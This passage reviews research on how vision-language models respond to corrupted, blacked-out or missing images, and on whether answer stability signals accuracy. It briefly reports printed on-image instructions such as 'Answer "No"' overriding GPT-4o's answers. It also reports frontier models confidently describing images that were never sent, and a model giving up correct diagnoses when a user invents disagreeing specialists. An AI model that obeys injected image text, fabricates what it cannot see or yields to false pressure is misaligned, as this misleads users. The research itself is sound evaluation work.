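On average, however, support for an unchanged answer weakened only slightly. For answers that were right both times, the probability of the chosen option fell by 0.019. About four-fifths of the average RAS of −0.08 comes from answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. RAS also ranks the 13 models almost exactly as the plain accuracy drop does (rank correlation 0.96). It is more useful for examining individual questions or comparing corruptions than for choosing a model.

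RAS also can't replace an agreement score when the tester has no labels, because $G$ requires the correct answer. Missing option probabilities are less of a problem, because they can be estimated. For a model behind a commercial interface, the researchers asked each question repeatedly and used how often the model chose each option as that option's probability. On 100 questions with one corruption, this gave Qwen3-VL-Plus a RAS of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from its actual probabilities.

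### Evidence that stable answers are more often right

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025), a study of milder image changes, points the other way. It tested how often models change their answers when the image hardly changes. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, but "no" after a two-pixel shift to the left. In such flips, the probability swung widely rather than moving slightly around 0.5.

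Each image had 27 altered versions. Eight shifted it sideways by up to 16 pixels, eight added or cropped a border of up to 16 pixels, and three reduced it to 90% of its size, two of them with padding. Two rotated it by 30 degrees, and six printed red text on it, such as *Answer "No"*. The printed instructions changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers on 92% of the images tested, while no other kind of change affected more than 19%.

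On NaturalBench, whose questions have two possible answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer on about 7% of the altered images, and on at least one altered version of 36% of the original images. Across five open-weight models, the share of altered images that changed the answer ranged from 4 to 9%, and the share of original images with at least one such version ranged from 23 to 52%. The most stable model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest of the five, from 2023.

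Rosenfeld and colleagues call a question visually stable if the model gives the same answer to the original image and every altered version. They also tested stability when a language model rephrased the question or translated it into other languages. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench, with the last column calculated from the other figures.

| Questions on which the answer stayed the same | Share of all questions | Accuracy on them | Accuracy on the rest |
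|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, for comparison | 100% | 79% | – |
| Under rephrasing | 67% | 85% | 66% |
| Under image changes | 71% | 88% | 56% |
| Under both | 55% | 89% | 66% |
| Under both and translation | 43% | 91% | 69% |

Visually stable answers were right 88% of the time and the others about 56%, which is little better than guessing between two options. The 56% figure assumes that 71% of questions were visually stable, but the same paper elsewhere gives 64%. That share would put accuracy on the unstable questions at about 62%, still far below 88%.

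Keeping only stable answers removes many errors, but far from all. If 12% of the stable answers are wrong, the model is consistently wrong on about 8.5% of all questions, which account for 40% of its errors. Requiring answers to be stable under rephrasing and translation as well reduces that share to about 18%, but then more than half of the questions fail the test.

Visual stability also appears to be closely tied to confidence. It had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's confidence but only 0.26 with stability under rephrasing. That would explain both results, since a model with low confidence changes its answer easily and is also wrong more often. It also suggests that stability will fail to separate right answers from wrong ones when a model is confident in its mistakes.

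*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports such overconfidence in a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On VQAv2, a test with open questions, the model's confidence was nearly constant at about 0.999, although only 55.6% of its answers were right. The study's blur test doesn't show how many of the wrong answers would have stayed the same, because it used only 100 images, all of which both tested models had answered correctly before blurring.

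### Predicting a large model's errors from small ones

Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the stability of small models to predict whether a larger one was right. For each question, they recorded which kinds of change altered the open-weight models' answers. They trained a linear classifier on three-quarters of the questions to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly, and tested it on the remaining quarter.

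Gemini answered 82% of NaturalBench questions correctly. The classifier selected a group of answers that was 92% correct and included 40% of all Gemini's correct answers. At the same precision, selecting by Gemini's own confidence captured only 21% of the correct answers. When both methods selected the same number of correct answers, 87% of the answers selected by confidence were right.

The method takes little compute because the large model has to answer each question only once. But training the classifier requires a labelled set of questions, so the method isn't reference-free. Open-weight models agreed only fairly weakly on which questions were visually stable, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.11 to 0.35, so they fail on the same questions less often than the result might suggest. Much of the predictive power may come from questions that are easy for every model.

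### Flagging wrong answers by how much they vary

*VL-Uncertainty* also used stability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues flagged answers that varied too much when they blurred the image and reworded the question. In all 40 combinations of ten models and four benchmarks, this method classified answers as right or wrong more accurately than repeated sampling on the unchanged input.

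The gain varied greatly. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the method was right about 54 to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On ScienceQA it reached 92% for InternVL2-26B, but repeated sampling reached 91.3%. These figures also need comparing with a rule that ignores stability and accepts every answer, which is right 90% of the time if the model answers 90% of the questions correctly.

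The choice of image change mattered more than expected. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, rewording with blur gave 82.1%, compared with 74.3% for rewording alone. Zhang and colleagues replaced the blur with eleven other changes, including noise, brightness, rotation and cropping, and none beat the 74.3% from rewording alone. Erasing part of the image gave 64.7%, probably because this sometimes removed the part that showed the correct answer.

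They take the success of blur as evidence that a good test should keep the picture's meaning. But noise and small brightness changes also keep the meaning, and neither helped.

The 82.1% figure is probably too favourable. Three other ranges of blur strength gave 74.3 to 76.1%, and using a larger model to reword the questions gave 73.4%. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, so the gap between 82.1% and 74.3% is 17 answers. The researchers also compared these settings on the same questions they used for the headline result. The improvements on the other models and benchmarks are stronger evidence, since the method used the same threshold throughout.

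### Does stability rank models?

Most of the evidence that stability can rank whole models comes from image classifiers. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared 150 classifiers on eight test sets with the same kind of objects as ImageNet. They rotated each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or turned it grey, and measured what they call effective invariance. If the classifier gives the original image the label $\hat y$ with confidence $\hat p$, and the altered image the label $\hat y_t$ with confidence $\hat p_t$, then

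$$\mathrm{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t} & \text{if } \hat y=\hat y_t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Two matching predictions with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 score 0.85, and two with confidences of 0.4 and 0.3 score 0.35. Exact match would give both pairs a 1. The average score can be computed without true labels, and for rotation its correlation with accuracy was above 0.9 on the main test sets, with accuracy put on a scale that spreads out values near 0 and 100%. Even on two very hard sets, where 83 of the classifiers were right less than 20% of the time, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.86.

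Weighting by confidence seems to matter. Deng and colleagues compared effective invariance with a measure of the distance between the two full sets of probabilities, which ignores whether the label stayed the same. On four test sets, effective invariance correlated with accuracy at 0.91 to 0.93, while the distance measure correlated strongly on only one.

The setting also made the task easier than it is for vision-language models. With up to 1,000 labels, two answers rarely match by chance. The classifiers ranged from old networks to models trained on hundreds of millions of images, and more training data improved both accuracy and stability. Effective invariance still doesn't distinguish consistent wrong answers from consistent right ones. A classifier that calls a wolf a husky twice, each time with confidence 0.95, scores 0.95.

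For vision-language models, the closest comparison is *MM-R³*, a benchmark of consistency under changes that keep the meaning. Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on its three tasks. In the first, models answer reworded versions of a question. In the second, they describe photographs of places repainted in four styles, such as mosaic and greyscale. In the third, they identify an object covered by different masks.

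Consistency was the share of answer pairs with a sentence similarity above 0.7. Accuracy was the share of answers that contained the correct word or phrase.

Chou and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency often diverge, and the masking task is the clearest example. BLIP-2 was the most consistent model, at 82.4%, but only 27.9% of its answers were right. Its consistency was still 77.8% when they counted only its wrong answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most accurate model, at 55.3%, but its consistency was 45.2%.

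Part of the gap between consistency and accuracy comes from strict scoring. People who took the same test were 95% consistent and 66% accurate, since a reasonable answer such as "baseball player" counts as wrong if the label is "person".

The accuracy and consistency rankings are more similar than this case suggests. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between accuracy and consistency is 0.78 for reworded questions, 0.75 for repainted images and 0.52 for masks. The repainting result is the weakest evidence of the three because no model exceeded 17% accuracy on those images.

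Chou and colleagues also showed that a developer can raise consistency with little effect on accuracy. They added a small trainable module to BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 and trained it on reworded questions, repainted images and masked images. On reworded questions, both models' consistency rose by about ten points, while LLaVA's accuracy rose by 1.8 points. If developers train for agreement this way, past correlations between agreement and accuracy will poorly predict the accuracy of later models.

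### Why stability can sort answers and still fail to rank models

The results fit together once a model's accuracy is split by whether its answers survived corruption. If $\alpha_{\text{same}}$ is the clean accuracy on pairs where the answer stayed the same, and $\alpha_{\text{changed}}$ the clean accuracy on the others, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}=c\,\alpha_{\text{same}}+(1-c)\,\alpha_{\text{changed}}$$

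Stability helps separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones if $\alpha_{\text{same}}$ is well above $\alpha_{\text{changed}}$. An agreement score ranks models correctly only if $\alpha_{\text{same}}$ also varies little from one model to the next, because the score measures only $c$ in the formula.

In this invented example, each model answers 1,000 questions, each with one clean and one corrupted image:

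| | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that stayed the same | 900, of which 540 right (60%) | 700, of which 630 right (90%) |
| Answers that changed | 100, of which 30 right (30%) | 300, of which 150 right (50%) |
| Agreement score | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Clean accuracy | 57% | 78% |

For both models, a stable answer is much more likely to be right than an unstable one, so a user of either model could reasonably trust its stable answers more. Model K has the higher agreement score but is wrong far more often than model L. Even K's stable answers are only slightly more reliable than L's average answer to an unstable question.

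Bench-C shows the same pattern in real models. The published figures don't give the exact $\alpha_{\text{same}}$ for each model, but they put it between 29 and 39% for Emu3-Chat and between 65 and 73% for Qwen2.5-VL. Emu3-Chat's agreement was only four points higher, and Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate because its stable answers were right more often.

The studies also differ on whether a model's stable answers are more often right than its unstable ones. Stable answers were right far more often on NaturalBench but barely more often on Bench-C. Three differences between the tests probably explain most of this gap.

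- Bench-C keeps only questions on which small models wavered, which removes many of the questions that separate stable from unstable answers most clearly.
- Its stronger corruptions can change a right answer by hiding the evidence, whereas a shift of a few pixels leaves the evidence in place. Instability under mild changes is therefore a better sign that the model never had a firm basis for its answer.
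- The Bench-C comparison uses single pairs of answers, while Rosenfeld and colleagues require the same answer on 28 versions of an image. Surviving one corruption is much weaker evidence than surviving all of them.

Nobody has run both methods on the same questions, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes. It would be useful to apply the 27 mild changes to Bench-C's original pool of 4,000 questions and compare the results before and after the filter.

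A tester can measure $\alpha_{\text{same}}$ with a modest number of labels. If people check a random sample of 200 stable answers and find 24 wrong, about 12% of the model's stable answers are wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 7.5 to 16.5%. The tester has to sample from their own images and repeat the check for every model, because the rate for one model can be far off for another.

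## Stable answers that ignore the image

A model can also keep its answer because the answer never depended on the image. When asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, it can reply "yellow" from what it learned in training, even if the photograph is blurred or missing. Researchers call such learned expectations language priors. If a model answers only from the question, so that $f(I,q)=h(q)$ for every image $I$, its clean and corrupted answers are both $h(q)$, and its agreement score is 1 for every corruption at every severity, apart from any random variation between runs.

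Comparing answers with labels doesn't always expose a model that ignores the image. If the model guesses that a banana is yellow, it will usually be right, because most bananas are yellow. A tester has to change or remove the image and see whether the answer changes too.

### How noise pushes answers towards language priors

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), by Leng, Zhang and colleagues, is an early study of this effect. They added random noise in steps to a picture of a black banana among other colourful fruit. As the noise grew, the probability of the answer "black" fell, and models came to favour "yellow" and "green". On ordinary photographs, noise also made models more likely to report objects that weren't there, especially objects that are common in the dataset or often appear beside something in the picture.

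A simplified calculation shows why this matters for agreement scores. Write $p(y\mid q)$ for the probability of answer $y$ from the question alone and $p(y\mid I,q)$ for its probability with the clean image. Suppose that noise leaves a fraction $\lambda$ of the image's influence:

$$p_\lambda(y)\;\propto\;p(y\mid q)^{1-\lambda}\,p(y\mid I,q)^{\lambda}$$

With invented numbers for the black banana, halving the influence of the image is enough to change the answer:

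| Answer | Question alone | Clean image | Noisy image, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| black | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| green | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

If a model is asked what colour a banana is and the photograph shows a yellow one, the question and the image both favour "yellow", so noise doesn't change the answer. A test set of typical photographs will therefore produce high agreement even from models that stop using the image at low noise levels. Adding photographs that contradict the expected answer, such as one of a black banana, makes high agreement harder to reach. A model that ignores images completely will still get high agreement, because it calls the black banana yellow with or without noise.

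Leng and colleagues used the effect to correct models' answers. Their method, visual contrastive decoding, runs the model on the image $I$ and on a noisy copy $I'$, and combines the raw scores $\ell$ that it gives each possible next word:

$$p_{\text{vcd}}(y)=\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y\mid I)-\alpha\,\ell(y\mid I')\big]$$

With $\alpha=1$, a word that scores 5 on both images stays at 5, while a word that scores 4 on the clean image and 1 on the noisy one rises to 7. The method therefore favours words whose scores drop when the image is noisy. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, it raised the F1 score by up to 7.4 points across LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL.

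Later results for the correction are weaker. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, tested it on LLaVA-1.5, and F1 changed by −1.1, +1.4 and +0.2 points on the three parts of POPE. On MMHal-Bench, a test with open-ended answers, it scored 1.33, below the 1.54 for ordinary sampling. These results cast doubt on the correction, but not on the observation that noise moves answers towards language priors.

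### Equal agreement under blur, unequal use of the image

In this invented example, two models answer 1,000 four-option questions with clean images, with blurred images and with no images.

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after blur | 900 | 900 |
| Same answer with no image | 850 | 300 |
| Answers that change without the image | 150 | 700 |
| Of these, unchanged by blur, at least | 50 (33%) | 600 (86%) |

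Both models have an agreement score of 0.90. But Model M gives the same answer without the image on 85% of questions, and blur is unlikely to change those answers. Model N does so on 30%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. If blur leaves all 850 of M's image-independent answers unchanged, only 50 of its 900 stable answers are to questions where the image made a difference.

The percentages in the last row are minimums. If blur changed ten of M's 850 image-free answers, M would have kept 60 of the other 150, or 40%. A tester who has all three answers to each question can count this directly. With $f(\varnothing,q_i)$ as the answer given without an image, a possible score, offered here as a suggestion, is

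$$A_{\text{dep}}=\frac{\#\{i:\;f(T(I_i),q_i)=f(I_i,q_i)\ \text{and}\ f(I_i,q_i)\neq f(\varnothing,q_i)\}}{\#\{i:\;f(I_i,q_i)\neq f(\varnothing,q_i)\}}$$

The agreement score can be restricted to answers that change when the image is removed. This restricted score needs no labels, but it can't be computed for a model whose answers never change without the image, and it is unreliable when few of them do.

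A model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image. For example, it may identify a banana as yellow from the image when it would have guessed yellow anyway. M's 85% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share of answers given without using the image, provided that removing the image doesn't cause refusals.

### Driving questions with black images

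In autonomous driving, some models seem robust because they don't rely on the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built DriveBench, which tests 12 models on clean images, images with 15 types of corruption, and fully black images. The questions cover what other road users are doing, what they will do next, and how the car should behave. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, scored the answers and their explanations out of 100.

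| GPT-4o's score | Clean | Corrupted, average | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 |
| Prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 |

When people answered part of the test, their scores fell from 47.7 on clean images to 38.3 on corrupted ones for perception, and from 69.5 to 54.1 for behaviour. This suggests that the corruptions did hide useful information.

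Fluent explanations raise the scores in the table, so accuracy on the multiple-choice questions is a better measure. Guessing gets about 33% of the perception questions and 25% of the behaviour questions right.

| Model | Perception, clean | Perception, black | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 | 25.5 | 24.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
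| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 55.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 | 24.0 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 36.5 |

The first three models lost almost nothing on perception. The questions give an object's coordinates and name the camera that saw it, and a model can guess the direction of travel from these. Answers were also predictable in the dataset behind DriveBench because about 79% of the car's movements were "going straight", although Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" under every corruption, whatever the picture showed, so its agreement score on those questions would be perfect.

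The other three models lost 20 to 37 points on perception, so the pattern isn't universal. GPT-4o's behaviour scores are at chance with or without the image, so they are weak evidence about its use of images. The study also reports no agreement scores. Except where LLaVA-1.5 gave constant answers, a model could score the same on clean and black images and still change many of its answers.

Stability also depended on the prompt. When Xie and colleagues named the corruption in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell on 14 of the 15 corruptions, by up to 14 points, and models more often replied that they couldn't tell. LLaVA-1.5 hardly changed, although it could often name the corruption when asked directly. If the prompt in an agreement test doesn't mention image quality, a model may therefore give confident, stable answers even though it would express doubt if told about the damage.

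### Objects that are masked or swapped

Newer models clearly use images, but often only roughly. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open-weight models, six of them on all of the experiments below. They blacked out parts of each picture, mixed it with random noise, or removed it. These are some of the accuracies on POPE, in percent:

| Model | Clean | 75% blacked out | 75% noise | No image |
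|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 81 | 60 | 50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 80 | 54 | 57 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 76 | 72 | 50 |
| Molmo-7B | 95 | 77 | 75 | 51 |

Without an image, the models' accuracy fell to about 50%, chance level, so the stable answers on damaged pictures can't come from the question alone. The quarter of a picture that is left often shows enough of a kitchen or a street to suggest what else is there.

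For yes-or-no questions, these accuracies also limit the possible agreement score. If a model always answers yes or no and is right on a share $a$ of clean images and $b$ of altered ones, its agreement score lies between $1-\min(a+b,\,2-a-b)$ and $1-|a-b|$. Qwen3-VL-32B must therefore have given the same answer as on the clean image for 77 to 85% of the blacked-out pictures and 46 to 54% of the questions without a picture. For this model and test, agreement on the blacked-out pictures is well above what the text alone would produce.

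The experiments on single objects are less reassuring. Lan and colleagues took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and located the object each question was about. They then blacked out the object's pixels, blacked out the whole box around it, or had an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Original | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
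|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Blacking out only the object leaves its outline, and a dog-shaped black patch is reasonable evidence of a dog. Replacing the object removes that evidence and makes "no" the right answer, yet the models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63% of cases. Some of those answers may be correct because the edit missed a second example of the object, but that is unlikely to explain them all. An agreement score would count every repeated "yes" as a success.

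Lan and colleagues also measured the support for each answer as $\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$. It was largest on the original images, near zero without an image, and in between after an object was blacked out. The answer can therefore stay "yes" while its support weakens, as with the option probabilities in Bench-C.

Offering "unknown" as a third answer made little difference to most models. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B never chose it, even with no image. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of images with 75% noise, but for only 5% of images with 75% blacked out and for none of the questions without an image. The corresponding rates for Gemma-3 were 78%, 9% and 0%. A model that answers "unknown" when an image is noisy may still give a definite answer when the image is missing.

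### Scaling the damage by what the image adds

A model can lose little accuracy under corruption because it handles corrupted images well or because it used little information from the image to begin with. Saxena and colleagues separate these cases by dividing the accuracy drop by the visual gain. This table shows three of their models. The no-image accuracy and the average loss, both in percentage points, are calculated from the published figures.

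| Model and test | Clean | No image | Visual gain | Average loss | Loss as share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, MMBench | 90.7 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 1.7 | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, MMMU-Pro | 40.7 | 23.7 | 17.0 | 2.1 | 12.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMBench | 85.3 | 41.2 | 44.1 | 2.8 | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, MMMU-Pro | 33.0 | 22.2 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MMBench | 88.4 | 40.2 | 48.2 | 1.9 | 3.9% |
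| Qwen3-VL-4B, MMMU-Pro | 31.5 | 24.4 | 7.1 | −0.5 | −6.8% |

Across the nine main models, the image added 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so high stability on MMMU-Pro is weaker evidence of robust vision. Gemma-3, for example, lost about the same number of points on both tests when the images were corrupted, but that loss was a sixteenth of what the image had contributed on MMBench and nearly a quarter on MMMU-Pro.

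The share of the image's benefit lost to corruption can exceed 100%. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 7.4 points under the worst corruption of MMMU-Pro images, more than the 7.1 points that the images add, so it did slightly worse with corrupted images than with no images.

Its average loss was negative, so corruption slightly improved its accuracy. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model hardly relies on the image. The improvement is half a percentage point on 532 questions, or about three answers, which is too small to confirm much. The low visual gain of about 38 answers is better evidence that the model hardly relies on the image.

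Calculating visual gain requires knowing the correct answers. A label-free alternative is the share of answers that change when the image is removed, like the index in the August 2026 driving study by de Curtò and colleagues. The two measures can differ because a change from one wrong answer to another raises this share but doesn't affect accuracy.

### Frontier models and images that nobody sent

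Even strong models will answer questions about a missing image as if they could see it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this the mirage effect. They sent 200 questions, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each tested model gave a confident answer more than 60% of the time on average. With an added instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most gave confident answers 90 to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro supplied the letters and numbers of a Texas licence plate.

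GPT-5 classified an answer as a mirage unless it contained an admission that the image was missing or any sign of uncertainty. A short, bare answer therefore counted as a mirage even if it described nothing.

Asadi and colleagues then calculated a mirage score, which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Four models averaged 70 to 80% across six benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the high end. Like relative accuracy, the ratio doesn't correct for guessing. On VQA-RAD, a yes-or-no test among the six, a model that is right 80% of the time with images would have a mirage score of 63% if it guessed at random without them.

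Without the image, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention that it was missing. Many benchmark designers use the first kind of prompt to find questions that don't need an image. In an agreement test, it may make a model seem more dependent on images than it is, which is another reason to keep the prompt unchanged in control runs.

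A model without an image doesn't always give the same answer, however. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several medical images that they hadn't attached, 200 times each, and its diagnoses varied from run to run. When asked for the language of a missing newspaper page, it answered "Spanish", but "Chinese" with a lower thinking setting. Ignoring the image leads to near-perfect agreement only if the question strongly favours one answer or the settings make the model repeat the same choice. When many answers are plausible and the model picks its words at random, its answers will vary across repeated runs, which shows that it is making them up.

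One proposed remedy is to drop questions that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly this way. MicroVQA, a test on microscope images with up to five options per question, shrank from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

The filter also removes questions that the models guess correctly. Three models guessing independently among five options would remove about 49% of the questions by chance, so the 77% removed here overstates how many questions can be answered from the text alone. The remaining score of 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-5.1 may have kept many of the wrong answers that the text suggested even when it had the picture, though the published totals don't show whether it did. If so, those answers would also be stable under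 blur.

These models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Asadi and colleagues argue that accuracy on these benchmarks often can't show whether a model used the image, not that models never use images.

### Medical answers with and without the picture

Medical questions often come with a written case history, which may be enough for a diagnosis. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) used 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, all written to require an image such as a scan or heart tracing. In earlier runs, a frontier model had given the same correct answer to 38 of them all ten times with the image and all ten times with a white rectangle in its place. It had reliably needed the image for only four. It got seven wrong both with and without the image, and its answers to the other 11 varied.

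In the new runs, the model answered all 38 questions in the first group correctly with the image and 37 with the white rectangle. The scores are close mostly because the researchers had chosen those questions because the model could answer them both ways. The share of supposedly image-based questions that fell into this group, 38 of 60, is more informative. Blur would probably not change most of those answers.

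Felizzi and colleagues tested whether a model defends an answer less firmly when it has no image to support it. They challenged the model's answers in words instead of corrupting images. In one version, the user only asked the model to reconsider. In the other, the user claimed that three specialists had agreed on a different diagnosis.

| First challenge | Changed answer, real image | Changed answer, white rectangle |
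|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three invented specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

The model gave up most of its answers both with and without an image, and those given without one were no easier to overturn. A second frontier model gave up fewer. On the 38 matched questions under the stronger challenge, it gave up 34.2% with the image and 36.8% without. So stability under verbal pressure did not show which answers depended on an image.

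The study is small, with 60 questions and one main model. Two runs with the real images gave the same initial answer on 57 questions, and two runs with white rectangles did so on 55, so some of the measured changes are ordinary variation between runs. The results also concern verbal pressure rather than blur, and blur could still affect answers that used the picture differently from answers that didn't.

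### When answering without the image is reasonable

Context is often good evidence. A doctor reads the case history before looking at the scan, and a driver in fog expects the car ahead to keep going straight. A model that relies on context when the image is poor will be right more often than one that guesses at random, so its stable answers are useful to someone who needs a sensible default.

These default answers are right only for typical cases. When a car turns unexpectedly, a driving system needs its camera most, and an answer based on context is wrong but stays the same when the image is corrupted. A test with enough unusual cases shows how much the defaults reduce accuracy. Asadi and colleagues argue that a model asked about a missing image should say that it is missing and request it.

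Some questions don't need the image, and a model shouldn't lose credit for answering them from the text. These questions should be reported separately because they measure knowledge or reading, which corrupting the image doesn't test.

Two of these studies also show the known weakness of blank-image controls, which is that models can react to the blank image itself. Phi-3 scored 17.5% on DriveBench's perception questions when given black images, far below the 33% expected from guessing, so the images must have pushed it towards particular wrong answers or unusable replies. The model in Felizzi and colleagues' study remarked on the white rectangle for 35 of the 60 questions, but still answered 29 of those confidently.

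Such reactions mostly reduce agreement with the clean answers. High agreement between the clean and no-image answers is therefore fairly strong evidence that the model does not need the image, at least where chance matches are rare. Low agreement is weaker evidence that the model uses the image well.

### Captions and other open-ended answers

Captions are harder to test this way, because a model can't produce the right caption from the prompt "Describe this image" alone. But once it has written "A kitchen with a wooden table", it can add a sink and a refrigerator from general knowledge. If its captions for the clean and corrupted images begin alike, they may then agree on details that came from neither image.

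Zhao and colleagues measured this word by word. They ran models with their visual features and with those features set to zero, and compared the probabilities of each word $w$ at position $t$:

$$\Delta_t(w)=\log P(w\mid\text{image})-\log P(w\mid\text{no image})$$

For LLaVA-1.5, the average gap fell from 0.39 in the first half of the output to 0.07 in the second, so the image made a typical word about 1.5 times as likely early on but only 1.07 times as likely later. For Shikra, another older model, the gap fell from 1.13 to 0.41. InstructBLIP's gap was close to zero throughout. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the way the model combines image and text, so the measure doesn't work for every design.

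The gap is also a poor detector of individual errors. On 50 photographs, it separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of 0.588, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's uncertainty about the next word, measured by entropy, would do slightly better, at 0.620, if low uncertainty were treated as the warning sign. Zhao and colleagues note that the gap beat entropy, but they treated high uncertainty as the warning sign, which scored 0.380, worse than chance.

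Lan and colleagues found that open-ended output depended somewhat on the image. On AMBER, which scores free descriptions, damaged images led models to invent more objects and mention fewer real ones, but the changes stayed limited until the image was gone. They also turned 117 questions about whether an object was present into open-ended ones and measured where the object's name ranked among the possible next words. Its median rank was 85 on the original images and 458 after they replaced the object. The swap clearly changed the probabilities, although the name was unlikely to appear in either case.

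None of these studies measures how much of the agreement between clean and corrupted captions would remain if the model wrote from text alone. A tester could estimate this by giving the model the first sentence of its clean caption without the image and having it continue. Details shared by both captions would be weak evidence that the model used the image if they also appeared in the continuation, and stronger evidence if they did not. The result would depend on how much of the caption the tester supplies, since a longer opening reveals more of the scene.
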